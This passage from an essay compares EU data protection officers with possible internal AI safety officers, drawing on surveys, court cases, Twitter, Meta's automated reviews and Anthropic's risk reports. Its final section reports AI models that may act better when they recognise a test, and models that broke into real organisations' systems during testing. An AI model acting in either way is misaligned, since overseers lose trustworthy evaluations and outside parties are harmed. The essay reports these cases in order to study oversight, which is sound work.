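| The DPO reports to top management once or twice a year | 45.64% |

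The figure for full-time work is weak evidence that DPOs have too little time, because the survey did not record how large the organisations were or what data they handled. A part-time DPO might serve a chain of hospitals or a village council, and a few hours a week could be enough for the council.

The 17% who take part in decisions are a clearer problem, because this is close to what the CJEU ruled out in X-FAB that same year. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents said that their DPO belonged to the highest level of management. On average, about one respondent in five also said that the DPO was responsible for ensuring that the organisation used data lawfully, a responsibility the GDPR gives to the organisation. Such DPOs have come to own the compliance they are supposed to oversee, perhaps without anyone intending it. Up to 15 of the authorities reported likely conflicts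 of interest or other risks to independence.

The survey's findings on impact assessments matter most for AI, because many companies are building their AI reviews from these assessments. Respondents assigned DPOs the task of monitoring the assessments less often than any other task, and in one country only 31.38% did so. But on average, more than a third of respondents had the DPO draft or carry out the assessments. A DPO who writes the hospital's assessment of the ranking system is badly placed to advise the hospital on the assessment's quality.

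DPOs also had less access to top management in practice than the regulation requires. One or two reports a year may be enough if the DPO can also go to the board with urgent matters, but the EDPB thought this needed further investigation. In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said they did not expect the DPO to report to top management at all. Three authorities found DPOs who were supposed to report to lower managers. One noticed organisation charts that connected the DPO to top management only by a dotted line.

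Between 0% and 4.35% of respondents, depending on the country, reported that a DPO had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. These low figures are encouraging but among the least reliable in the survey. An employer that has punished its DPO unlawfully has good reason not to tell a regulator, and a DPO who has already left will not answer the questionnaire. The EDPB adds that DPOs with a conflict of interest may be less likely to report trouble. Penalties can also be less visible than dismissal. One authority pointed out that a DPO who does not control the data protection budget may hesitate to criticise the organisation for fear of cuts.

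Even so, some of the survey's findings were favourable. Authorities in Ireland, Latvia and Malta, and the supervisor of the EU institutions, found that organisations generally followed their DPO's advice. Ten authorities considered the overall results positive or satisfactory, while four called awareness and compliance low or insufficient. The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the report, says that most of the DPOs questioned did not receive instructions on how to do their work and thought they had the means to do it, but that too many others were not in that position.

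The survey suggests that most DPOs can give their opinion freely and that employers often act on it, but it does not show how demanding the advice was. A hospital would count as having followed its DPO's advice whether it rewrote its privacy notice or cancelled a contract for an AI system.

### How German officers describe it

German DPOs give mixed accounts of whether their independence holds in practice. They have had more time than most to find out, because Germany has required many companies to have a DPO since the 1970s.

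Some data protection officers describe real access to the board. They can take a problem to the directors without first persuading a department head. Colleagues who know this tend to settle matters earlier, so these officers seldom need to complain to the board. Protection against dismissal also lets them refuse to approve a popular project without worrying that they will lose their job in the next reorganisation.

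But the protection burdens employers, and German officers also say that some firms choose an external DPO because an outsider is easier to drop. The GDPR's ban on dismissal covers employees and contractors alike, as the CJEU pointed out in Leistritz, but the additional German protection restricts only the ending of employment, so it doesn't cover contractors. When a consultancy's one-year contract runs out, the client can decline to renew it without explaining why. Leistritz itself was trying to replace an employee with an outside service when it dismissed LH.

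Strengthening the position of one kind of officer can therefore push companies towards another kind. If a legislature gave strong tenure to in-house AI officers but not to consultants, companies might likewise hand AI oversight to outside firms that depend on contract renewals.

External officers have the advantage of not depending on the company for promotion, and those with many clients can risk losing one of them. But several authorities told the EDPB that external DPOs were taking on too many clients to give each one proper attention. A shared expert who visits twice a year could still explain the AI Act to a company, but would be unlikely to notice that a vendor had changed the model behind the company's claims system.

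The third complaint from German officers is weak enforcement. A DPO has no veto, so managers heed a warning mainly because a regulator might later agree with it. If managers think the regulator will never investigate, they can ignore the warning.

The enforcement record gives them some grounds for thinking so. Before the 2023 survey, ten of the participating authorities had taken action over the DPO rules. The Belgian authority had issued eight decisions between April 2020 and August 2023. The Dutch authority had treated a DPO's position mostly as an aggravating factor in fines for other breaches and had never issued a decision on that alone. In 2022 the Slovenian authority found that about 520 public bodies had failed to notify it of their DPOs, but it let them correct this without a penalty. In some countries the authority has no power to fine public bodies.

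The survey led to further action by national authorities. Croatia's authority began 417 enforcement actions, Sweden's opened formal investigations of all 48 organisations it had contacted, and Hungary's started 29 inquiries into public bodies. Such efforts help DPOs who have been giving the same unwelcome advice for years. They also show that an internal officer's influence varies with the resources of an outside authority, which the officer does not control.

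### Twitter under a new owner

Twitter offers a test under much harsher conditions than the survey could capture. Elon Musk bought the company on October 27, 2022, dismissed its top executives and within days cut about half the staff. On November 10 it emerged that three of the people responsible for keeping Twitter within the law had resigned: Lea Kissner, the chief information security officer; Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer; and Marianne Fogarty, the chief compliance officer.

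Their work had an unusual legal basis, an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Twitter had been under since 2011. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million and accept a stricter version, after the government accused it of targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for security. The new order required Twitter to assess the privacy and security risks of new products before launching them.

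Musk wanted new products quickly, and a paid version of the blue verification badge came out in the same week as the resignations. A company lawyer told colleagues in an internal message that engineers would now have to certify that their own work complied with the FTC's requirements. This would have moved the judgement from specialists to the people under the most pressure to launch. The FTC said it was following events at Twitter "with deep concern", and Musk told staff the company would comply with the order.

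The three executives did not explain their reasons in detail at the time, so it is not certain that they left in protest. But they all left within two weeks of the takeover, and the new owner's approach very probably played a part. They held the three functions that defenders of existing departments would trust with AI risk. Their senior titles, and a binding government order that required much of their work, did not keep them in their posts.

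The protections of a DPO might have slowed things down, because Musk could not lawfully have ordered a DPO to approve the new badge or dismissed one for refusing. But these executives resigned, and some European protection was already in place, since Kieran had also served as Twitter's DPO under the GDPR. Even when the law stops an employer from removing an overseer, the owner can still ignore the overseer, and the overseer can still decide that the job is not worth keeping.

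A later episode at the same company gives more support to legal constraints. In December 2022 Musk told staff to give several outside writers extensive access to Twitter's internal systems so that they could report on its past decisions. According to a letter that the FTC's chair sent to Congress in February 2024, long-serving security employees intervened and had staff look up material for the writers instead of giving them direct access. In the FTC's view, these employees kept Twitter from breaking the order.

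The employees who did this were less senior than the three who left, but they had an order that applied to the company whoever owned it, an agency that was plainly watching, and control over the accounts the writers would have needed. An AI company's safety staff would be in a similar position if they could restrict access to a model and cite a binding rule that required it. The FTC's order did not depend on any particular officer keeping the job, which may be its most useful feature for anyone designing protection against an owner determined to move fast.

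This is only one company with an unusual owner, and most boards would worry more than Musk did about an order that came with a $150 million penalty. But a precedent for AI has to cover unusual cases too, because the decision most likely to cause serious harm is one that a powerful person badly wants to make.

### Whether the rules are about to change

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a broad revision of EU digital law. Among other changes to the GDPR, it would narrow the definition of personal data (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals*, 2025). It would not change Articles 37 to 39, which contain the DPO rules.

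The member states agreed their own position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their compromise text amends fourteen articles of the GDPR, according to a note by the Council. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments rejected the narrower definition of personal data and added safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI models. They also want to limit cookie banners and have companies report security incidents through national portals. None of the changes that White describes affects the DPO. This could still change, because the European Parliament had not yet settled its position and the institutions will negotiate the final text.

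A reform can also weaken the DPO without amending those three articles. In January 2026 the German Government asked, in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), for small and medium-sized companies, low-risk data processing and some non-commercial activities to be exempted from the GDPR as far as EU and international law allowed. An organisation outside the regulation would have no duty under it to appoint a DPO. White mentions no such exemption in the position the governments agreed in October.

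The more immediate threat to the post comes from German national law. *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), an article on the German data protection blog de lege data, examines an Interior Ministry draft dated November 27, 2026. A German company must currently appoint a DPO if at least 20 people constantly work on automated processing of personal data. Companies of any size must also appoint one if their processing requires an impact assessment or if they handle data commercially for purposes such as market research. The draft would abolish all these duties from January 1, 2028 and leave only the GDPR's own requirement.

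The ministry presents the change as a reduction in bureaucracy. It put the change into a bill about administrative procedure and did not mention it in the official announcement. Companies without a DPO would still have to keep records, assess risks, report data breaches and answer people's requests, and the managing director would have to see to all of it. de lege data expects many companies to conclude, wrongly, that having no DPO means having no data protection duties.

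The loss of the second duty would particularly affect companies with AI products. A ten-person firm whose software screens job applicants may well need an impact assessment. If it does not handle sensitive data or monitor people on a large scale, it would no longer have to employ or hire anyone to give an independent view of that assessment.

The draft would also narrow the protection that saved LH's job. An in-house DPO would have the special German protection against dismissal only where EU law makes the appointment compulsory. A DPO appointed voluntarily would still have all the rights in the GDPR, including the ban on dismissal for doing the job, but the employer would no longer need a serious cause to dismiss them for other reasons, such as a restructuring. Leistritz had to appoint a DPO under German law, and the Federal Labour Court specifically asked about officers whom only national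 law requires. The draft contains no transitional rule, so officers in that group could lose the stronger protection as soon as it took effect, even though their work had not changed.

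## Were privacy officers captured?

The German rule on dismissal protects a data protection officer who wants to object, but it doesn't help if the officer has stopped noticing anything to object to. Some scholars think this has happened at many technology companies, where privacy departments have grown large and busy while the products go on collecting data much as before. If they are right, a company that gave AI risk to a similar department could expect a lot of paperwork that does little to make its AI safer.

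### Capture and two things that resemble it

An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. From outside, capture is easy to confuse with two other kinds of failure. Suppose the imaginary insurer starts using its claims agent even though the agent pays less to people who write poor English.

A weak privacy officer might find the problem and object in writing, but the head of claims goes ahead anyway. A sincere officer with the wrong tools might complete an assessment form that has no question about unequal payments and sign it in good faith. A captured officer knows about the payments and spends the week making sure the insurer could defend itself if a claimant sued. That officer may honestly believe that protecting the company is the job.

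The right remedy depends on which kind of officer a company has. A veto would help the weak officer, and a better form would help the sincere one, but a captured officer would rarely use the veto and would fill in the form to suit the company.

### How companies come to define the law they obey

The best-known theory of how this happens comes from employment law. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman asked why so much inequality remained in American workplaces fifty years after Congress banned job discrimination. Her answer was "legal endogeneity", the idea that companies end up supplying much of the meaning of the laws that regulate them. The law professor Ari Waldman sets out her theory in six stages in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020).

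1. **Congress passes a vague law.** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination at work but doesn't define it or tell judges how to recognise it.
2. **Professionals inside companies interpret it.** Personnel managers and in-house lawyers have to turn the law into instructions. They tend to treat the task as avoiding lawsuits, which is easier to plan for than ending bias.
3. **They build structures that look like law.** Companies write policies, appoint diversity officers and set up complaint procedures, and professionals copy the ideas from one another. Some of these structures work. Others are empty, such as a review board that rejects every complaint.
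4. **Management's values enter the law's meaning.** Edelman called this "managerialization". Compliance staff began to talk about diversity in general, and some of them gave differences in dress or communication style the same weight as race and sex. They also became the people who decided, case by case, what counted as discrimination.
5. **Companies use the structures against complaints.** Their lawyers point to the internal procedure when an employee sues. Employees start to believe that a company with a procedure must be obeying the law, and fewer of them pursue a claim.
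6. **Courts defer.** Judges first mention the structures, then treat them as relevant evidence, and finally accept their existence as proof that the company complied.

The US Supreme Court contributed to the last stage. In 1986 it said that merely having a complaints procedure would not protect an employer, but suggested that a good one might. In 1998 it set out a formal defence for employers who could show that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had failed to use the help on offer. This gave employers a strong reason to have a procedure, whether or not it worked.

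The result is symbolic compliance, meaning policies, offices and paperwork that signal obedience to a law without changing what the law was meant to change. Edelman thought some symbols had value, since a written policy can persuade staff that their employer is serious. Nobody in the six stages has to act in bad faith. By the end, judges have also adopted the company's view of the law, so an officer who wanted to resist that view would have nobody to appeal to.

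### Waldman's evidence from privacy departments

Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way. For the 2020 article, he attended industry conferences, surveyed and interviewed sellers of compliance software, watched their demonstrations, and drew on twenty months of interviews with privacy staff, lawyers and engineers. His 2021 book, *Industry Unbound*, reports on nearly four years of such fieldwork, including observation of how companies design products.

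Privacy law is vague in several places. The GDPR requires privacy "by design", but regulators have said little about what a designer must do. A company that relies on consent needs "explicit" consent for sensitive data and "unambiguous" consent for the rest, but the line between them is unclear. The FTC has repeatedly faulted companies for failing to give customers "adequate" notice without defining the word. By its own count, the agency averaged about ten privacy cases a year, which left companies plenty of time to settle on their own interpretations.

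Waldman also found that privacy staff interpreted the law as Edelman's personnel managers had. Under the GDPR, companies are meant to assess risks to people, but a deputy general counsel told him that many privacy risk programmes focused more on the company's risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Eleven of thirteen compliance professionals agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the group is small and the GDPR itself requires companies to keep records, so a conscientious officer might have agreed too.

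Waldman's observations of daily work are more persuasive. *Ari Waldman Interview*, a conversation about the book with fellow law professor Daniel Solove, includes some of them. At two companies, staff had reduced the impact assessment to a small chart that engineers kept on their desks. One of these companies told the engineers to "just check 'no'" in every box. The privacy professionals and lawyers behind the chart said they had to make things easy for engineers who did not understand privacy. An engineer who checked "no" in every box while adding location tracking to an app would have completed the assessment without anyone considering the tracking.

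Waldman also spent more than a week with the privacy team of a medium-sized company. The team worked hard and produced many reports, but nearly all of them were about giving customers more choice. The team called one review of the company's products comprehensive, but it covered only their privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie notices. The staff gave much broader reasons for having gone into privacy work. When asked why their work was narrower than those reasons, they said that readable policies built trust.

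In *Industry Unbound*, Waldman attributes this to a "coercive bureaucracy" that directs people's work until they accept its limits as normal. Managers decide what the privacy team works on, move money away from it, place its advocates under unsympathetic superiors and isolate it from other departments. A privacy officer who is repeatedly assigned to work on consent buttons starts to think that is what privacy means.

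That is a plausible account of how capture can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, but Waldman's evidence doesn't clearly separate capture from bad tools and weak officers. The desk chart is a bad tool, while lost budgets and poor reporting lines make an officer weak. The team that narrowed its own idea of privacy comes closest to capture, but even that team might have returned to the broader idea if its superiors had given it bolder assignments.

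### Audits and seals that changed little

Outside checks can also become symbolic. A 2011 FTC settlement required Google to have a qualified, independent outsider assess its privacy programme about every two years. These assessments could rely on management's assertions, whereas an auditor normally gathers evidence and reaches an independent conclusion.

The first assessment, in 2012, concluded that Google had a process for identifying reasonably foreseeable privacy risks, in wording that followed the FTC's order. As evidence, it cited Google's answers to the assessor's questions. Waldman read a redacted copy, so the assessor may have run tests that the public can't see. Citing the government's 2019 complaint against Facebook, he adds that reliance on such statements let that company repeatedly mislead the FTC in its own assessments.

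Privacy seals had a similar weakness. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies and let the sites display a badge. In 2014 the FTC took action against TRUSTe because it had not rechecked every certified site each year, despite promising to.

This evidence does not establish Waldman's final stage, in which regulators accept symbols as proof. One of his examples is a 2000 case in which the FTC mentioned that the online shop Toysmart held a privacy seal. But the FTC was suing Toysmart at the time, so the seal had not protected it from enforcement. The FTC also measured companies' data security against industry standards, which gave industry some influence over the test, but this is not the same as accepting whatever security policy a company has. Waldman acknowledges that the process in privacy law is incomplete.

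European practice gives some reason for optimism. The Belgian telecoms fine and the CJEU's test for conflicts of interest both depended on what the DPO decided rather than on the DPO's title. In both cases the authorities did not accept a DPO in name only, but they judged how the company had arranged the post, which is easier to establish than whether the officer's advice protected anyone's data.

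Waldman sees a further sign of trouble in proposed legislation. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, his later article, describes more than fifty American proposals for comprehensive privacy laws over three years. Most combined individual rights with internal compliance, such as impact assessments. He argues that lawmakers had grown so used to companies' routines that they mistook those routines for privacy law itself. A simpler explanation is that they copied the GDPR and California's privacy law, which already combined the two. Either way, legislators were adding duties to appoint officers, assess impacts and keep records before anyone had shown that such duties worked.

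### The case for the officers

Solove grants that Waldman's objections need an answer, but he thinks many privacy programmes are good on the whole. He points out that many privacy professionals care about the work, and he asks whether their programmes are inherently hollow or could succeed under better conditions.

Waldman replied that the approach itself is flawed, because even devoted staff work inside a company that makes its money from data. If he were a regulator, he would not rely on any internal programme. He would want access to company documents, continuous monitoring and severe penalties, and would judge a company by whether its products protected privacy.

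His fieldwork doesn't fully support the reply. Finding hollow programmes at several companies doesn't show that no programme could work, and he says in his 2020 article that many privacy professionals argue for privacy "strongly and effectively". Regulators also need help from people inside companies, such as the help Twitter's security employees gave the FTC.

Talk of company risk is also an unreliable sign of capture. Waldman concedes that the threat of a large fine can make executives take privacy seriously. An officer who wants to stop a harmful product may therefore talk about fines because the board will listen, and a captured officer would use the same words. The two would behave differently only when a product was likely to hurt people and unlikely to cost the company anything.

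Mulligan and Bamberger, whose interviews suggested that privacy reviewers need to be trusted insiders, are more hopeful still. In a separate interview about their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they told Solove that the strongest companies had a "boundary-spanning" privacy chief, a senior manager who follows what regulators, campaigners and customers expect and turns it into company practice. Some American privacy chiefs regarded the law as a minimum and described themselves as stewards of other people's data.

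On this view, vague law can give privacy officers influence, because executives need somebody to interpret requirements that are uncertain and keep changing. In France, where regulators had traditionally decided what privacy meant, the heads of privacy were more junior and their work was closer to box-ticking. Vagueness also gives a good officer room to do more than the law requires, whereas in Edelman's account it starts the decline. Vague law can't be the whole explanation, because the leading companies in Germany did as well as those in the United States under very different laws.

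The two sides use "managerialization" in opposite senses. Edelman and Waldman use it for the process by which business values displace a law's purpose, while Mulligan and Bamberger use it for the spread of privacy experts through business units, which they recommend.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is Yahoo. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Members of Congress, human rights groups and the press condemned the company. Several years later Yahoo fought in a secret court against the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data. Mulligan and Bamberger say the law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and money and started a human rights programme.

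The public condemnation had also changed and may have caused both the new programme and the new attitude. But Yahoo fought its later case in secret, so it could expect little immediate credit from customers for resisting. That makes it more likely that people inside the company had some effect.

Part of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers interviewed. Mulligan and Bamberger chose privacy chiefs known as leaders in the field and asked them and their colleagues how they worked. Waldman interviewed a broader mix that included former employees and engineers, some of whom thought about privacy more narrowly than the privacy office did. Both could be right about the same company, because the chief may have the board's attention while an engineer four levels down is still ticking "no".

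### What would tell the accounts apart

The most useful evidence would be products that a company stopped or altered on an officer's advice. If a company kept each product's first design, the officer's opinion and the released version, a researcher could count how often the opinion changed the design and check whether the company gave anything up as a result. A company gives up almost nothing by moving a consent button. But deciding not to collect users' locations, or postponing a launch by two months, shows that the officer had influence and used it against the company's immediate interest.

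Counting refusals alone would be a misleading way to judge whether a privacy officer was captured. Some German DPOs said colleagues settled problems early because they knew the officer could go to the board. Such an officer might go years without formally refusing anything, but so might one who approves everything. Comparing colleagues' first designs with the versions they submitted for formal review would distinguish the two, because the influential officer's colleagues would already have made changes.

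A researcher would also want cases where the legal risk was low but the likely harm was high. Defenders of vague laws would have a good example if an officer objected to a lawful feature because it could reveal which users visited a cancer clinic. If officers across many companies objected only when a fine was likely, the evidence would favor Waldman.

Companies rarely publish such records, and the EDPB survey did not measure how demanding a DPO's advice was. Yahoo is one case in which conduct changed, and Waldman's desk charts are two cases of reviews that could hardly have changed anything. These cases don't show how common either outcome is.

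### Ethics staff at technology companies

Companies that later hired people to work on the ethics of AI met similar difficulties. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studied "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, employees responsible for ethics across a company. It described three habits of thought that shaped their work: trust in talented people to judge for themselves, a preference for technical fixes, and the belief that a company can only be as ethical as the market allows. An ethics owner who accepted all three could work sincerely for years without asking whether the company should abandon a profitable product.

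The study predates today's AI systems, and most companies then had nobody in charge of AI governance. A later insider's account is consistent with its findings. Zvika Krieger, who was director of responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, told Allyn and Bond (2025) in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that some product teams' assessments of their own work had been "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and he blamed their incentives, since Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch.

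### Meta hands its reviews to machines

Krieger was commenting on a change in how Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reviews product updates. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before Meta could send it to billions of users. In 2025, Allyn and Bond of the American broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

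Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements and launches. People review a project if it involves a new kind of risk or the team wants more advice, but according to the documents, the team largely decides whether to request that review. EMARKETER relayed an earlier report by The Information that privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches.

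Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human experts for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that it was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Both can be true, because a change to a teenager's account settings can be low-risk. But under the new process, the team that wants to launch the change would often be the one judging its risk.

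In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 of them according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, attributed the cuts to automation.

Protti (2026) gave a fuller defence the following spring in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*. Protti wrote that Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that experts used to spend hours gathering information for the forms. AI now fills in much of the documentation and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases it does a "first pass", and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest questions. Protti wants manual processes to be "the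 fallback — not the default".

This description sounds more reassuring than the 2025 documents, in which a project could receive an instant decision and launch without human review. Meta may have added checks since then, or the experts who double-check the system may look only at a sample of its decisions, which would fit both descriptions. Protti's account doesn't give the share of launches that a person reviews beforehand.

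How much Meta's change matters depends partly on what the old reviews accomplished. If they were mostly box-ticking, as Waldman would expect, automating them makes them faster, loses little and may make them more consistent. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with human checks. But if Mulligan and Bamberger are right that embedded experts make the difference, Meta has removed some of the people who made its reviews useful. One employee close to the process said the reviewers were there to provide "the human perspective of how things can go wrong".

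A privacy chief who gives up part of the department's control over launches may have been captured by the product teams, or may have noticed that reviewers were wasting time on trivial updates. Meta announced internally that its European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union, which suggests that outside rules made some difference.

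Some of Meta's other work could take compliance beyond paperwork. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes privacy controls that apply when Meta's software accesses data and are intended to keep a requirement in force as the data move between systems. An outside auditor could test such a control by attempting a forbidden use, but can only read a completed checklist. But the software can enforce only the rules that someone has chosen to write.

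Meta also knows how to measure results. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) evaluates a separate system that approves low-risk changes to the company's code. The system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Engineers later reversed these a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents, meaning failures in live systems, at one fiftieth of the rate. The system handles changes that already look safe, so the comparison makes it look better than it is. A similar count for Risk Review, such as how many approved launches later needed a privacy repair, would still be far more informative than Meta's usual figures. The company's *Privacy Progress Update* reports over $8 billion of spending since 2019 and more than 3,000 people who work mainly on privacy, which measure effort.

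### Signs an outsider could see

Regulators, journalists and customers usually can't read an officer's private advice, but they can look for the signs below, each of which also has an innocent explanation. The list is the author's own, drawn from the cases above.

| Sign of possible capture | Where an outsider could look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An assessor's evidence consists of the company's own statements | Published assessments and regulators' files | The company redacted the real tests |
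| The company reports money, staff and reviews, but no products changed | Privacy pages and annual reports | Abandoned designs are trade secrets |
| Nearly all the office's work concerns notices and consent | Published policies and talks by staff | The office publishes only its least sensitive work |
| Teams under review decide whether they need a human reviewer | Leaked procedures and court filings | Most of their projects are trivial |
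| The office loses its power to delay a launch | Reorganisation notices and press reports | Another independent department has gained it |
| Outsiders quickly find serious problems in approved products | Regulators' cases and independent research | Famous companies attract more scrutiny |

Problems that outsiders find are probably the most useful sign of capture, because the company has the least control over them. A former Meta employee told Allyn and Bond that scrutiny of the company's new products "regularly finds issues the company should have taken more seriously". Such a pattern shows that the reviews are failing, but a weak officer or a badly designed form could produce it as easily as capture could.

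The officer's response to a failure can help separate these explanations. An officer who warned about the problem but lacked the power to stop it will want the warning on record and more power next time. An officer who acted in good faith but missed the problem will change the approval form. Capture becomes the more likely explanation if the officer defends the approval because the paperwork was complete, and the next product is approved using the same form.

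## Does the precedent carry over to AI developers?

AI developers differ in four ways from the organizations where a data protection officer (DPO) works, and some of these differences make a similar officer more necessary. A DPO who defends an approval by pointing to completed forms is at least relying on a law that requires them, while an AI officer would often have no such law. The DPO also works with systems that an expert can usually understand, reviews them before they affect anyone, and can turn to a regulator.

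### Limits that developers write for themselves

The GDPR is vague in places, but it gives a DPO definite rules to cite. If the hospital kept patients' records for thirty years without a reason, its DPO could cite the rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary. An AI officer who thought a new model was too good at finding security flaws could not cite a rule that limits that ability.

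California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But each large developer writes its own framework for managing that risk. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

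The frameworks also leave much undecided. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe", with no way to measure them, and most companies reserve the right to decide later whether to take drastic steps such as a pause. An officer who monitored compliance would be checking the company against commitments that it wrote and can change.

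Anthropic's experience shows how this could go wrong. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that AI systems take over AI research and speed it up beyond human control. The company had changed its threshold for this danger since its previous report. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

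The public version of the report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain, putting the central estimate just below two and allowing that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. No statute defines how much acceleration is too much or how to measure it, so an internal officer who wanted to raise the alarm at 1.97 could have lost the argument over how the figure was calculated.

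The lack of detailed law makes a DPO-like office weaker but also more necessary, because without such an office the people who build the models set, interpret and revise their own limits.

If executives don't fear that a regulator might one day disagree with them, the officer's reading of a vague promise is just one opinion among several. Mulligan and Bamberger found that vague law gave American privacy chiefs more influence, but those chiefs worked for companies that had this fear. Opponents of detailed rules argue that they would soon be out of date, and Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be practical when the technology is so uncertain.

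### Judging a system that its makers do not fully understand

A DPO can usually trace a patient's record from the admission form to the database and on to an outside vendor. Nobody can trace an AI model's behaviour so easily, so its developers infer what it might do from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's Risk Report argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but lists as a limitation that they may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An officer trained only in data protection law could confirm that the report covers every required topic, but could hardly judge whether that argument is right.

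Specialists also have trouble interpreting the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it.

A defender of the DPO model could reply that overseers can test the reasoning of a system's makers even though they seldom know the system as well. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research. Its reviewers had not trained the model, but they found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

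This reply seems right to me only for an office with technical staff.

Such people are scarce, and many of them have worked for the companies they would oversee. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across the company. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He can probably judge a safety test as well as anyone inside the company, but he will be judging a former employer and a field he helped create. He is keeping his government post, where he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

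The difficulty of the technology makes an office of one lawyer less effective. It also strengthens the case for independent technical judgement somewhere in the company, because the board is even less able to evaluate the researchers' claims.

### Harm before release

The GDPR applies as soon as an organisation starts handling personal data, so the hospital's DPO would have a say over a trial that used real patients' records. An AI officer who reviewed only finished models would get involved much later, even though AI models have already harmed outsiders during testing.

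Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. During testing, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the connection. One incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

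Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar experience when it tested Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In another case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

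Anthropic's Risk Report argues that the kinds of misalignment the company knows about, or that appear only in particular situations, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use.

These cases make the DPO's right to early involvement more valuable at an AI developer than at a hospital. An officer who had to give an opinion before each hacking test could have asked Anthropic's evaluation partner to prove that the test machines were offline. Asking for that proof requires no knowledge of how a model works.

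Security chiefs argue that automatic barriers and a team on call stop a fast accident better than a written opinion does. They are right once a test is running, but there is time for advice before it starts, and the wrong configuration could have been found then.

The volume of material is a harder problem. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. No officer could read more than a tiny fraction of those transcripts, so an AI overseer may have to rely on the developer's own model to find out what the developer's models have done.

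### The DPO's line to a regulator

Because the DPO is the supervisory authority's contact point, the hospital must publish the DPO's contact details and send them to the authority. If the impact assessment shows a high risk that the hospital cannot reduce, the hospital must consult the authority before it starts using the ranking system, and the DPO is the contact for that consultation too.

The authority can demand documents and order the hospital to stop using the data. The DPO owes the hospital confidentiality, but regulators interpret that duty as allowing the DPO to ask them for advice.

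AI developers in Europe face similar oversight from the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) and can request information about them. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary pledges for AI safety, so an American AI officer with all of a DPO's rights would have much less government backing.

An internal officer is more necessary where no regulator is watching, because nobody else will do the checking. But the officer is also less effective there. German DPOs complained that managers ignore warnings when they expect no enforcement.

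Some developers now offer to let private evaluators inside the company. Whether these evaluators can substitute for the regulator depends on what they may see and publish, and on whether employees can speak to them safely.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

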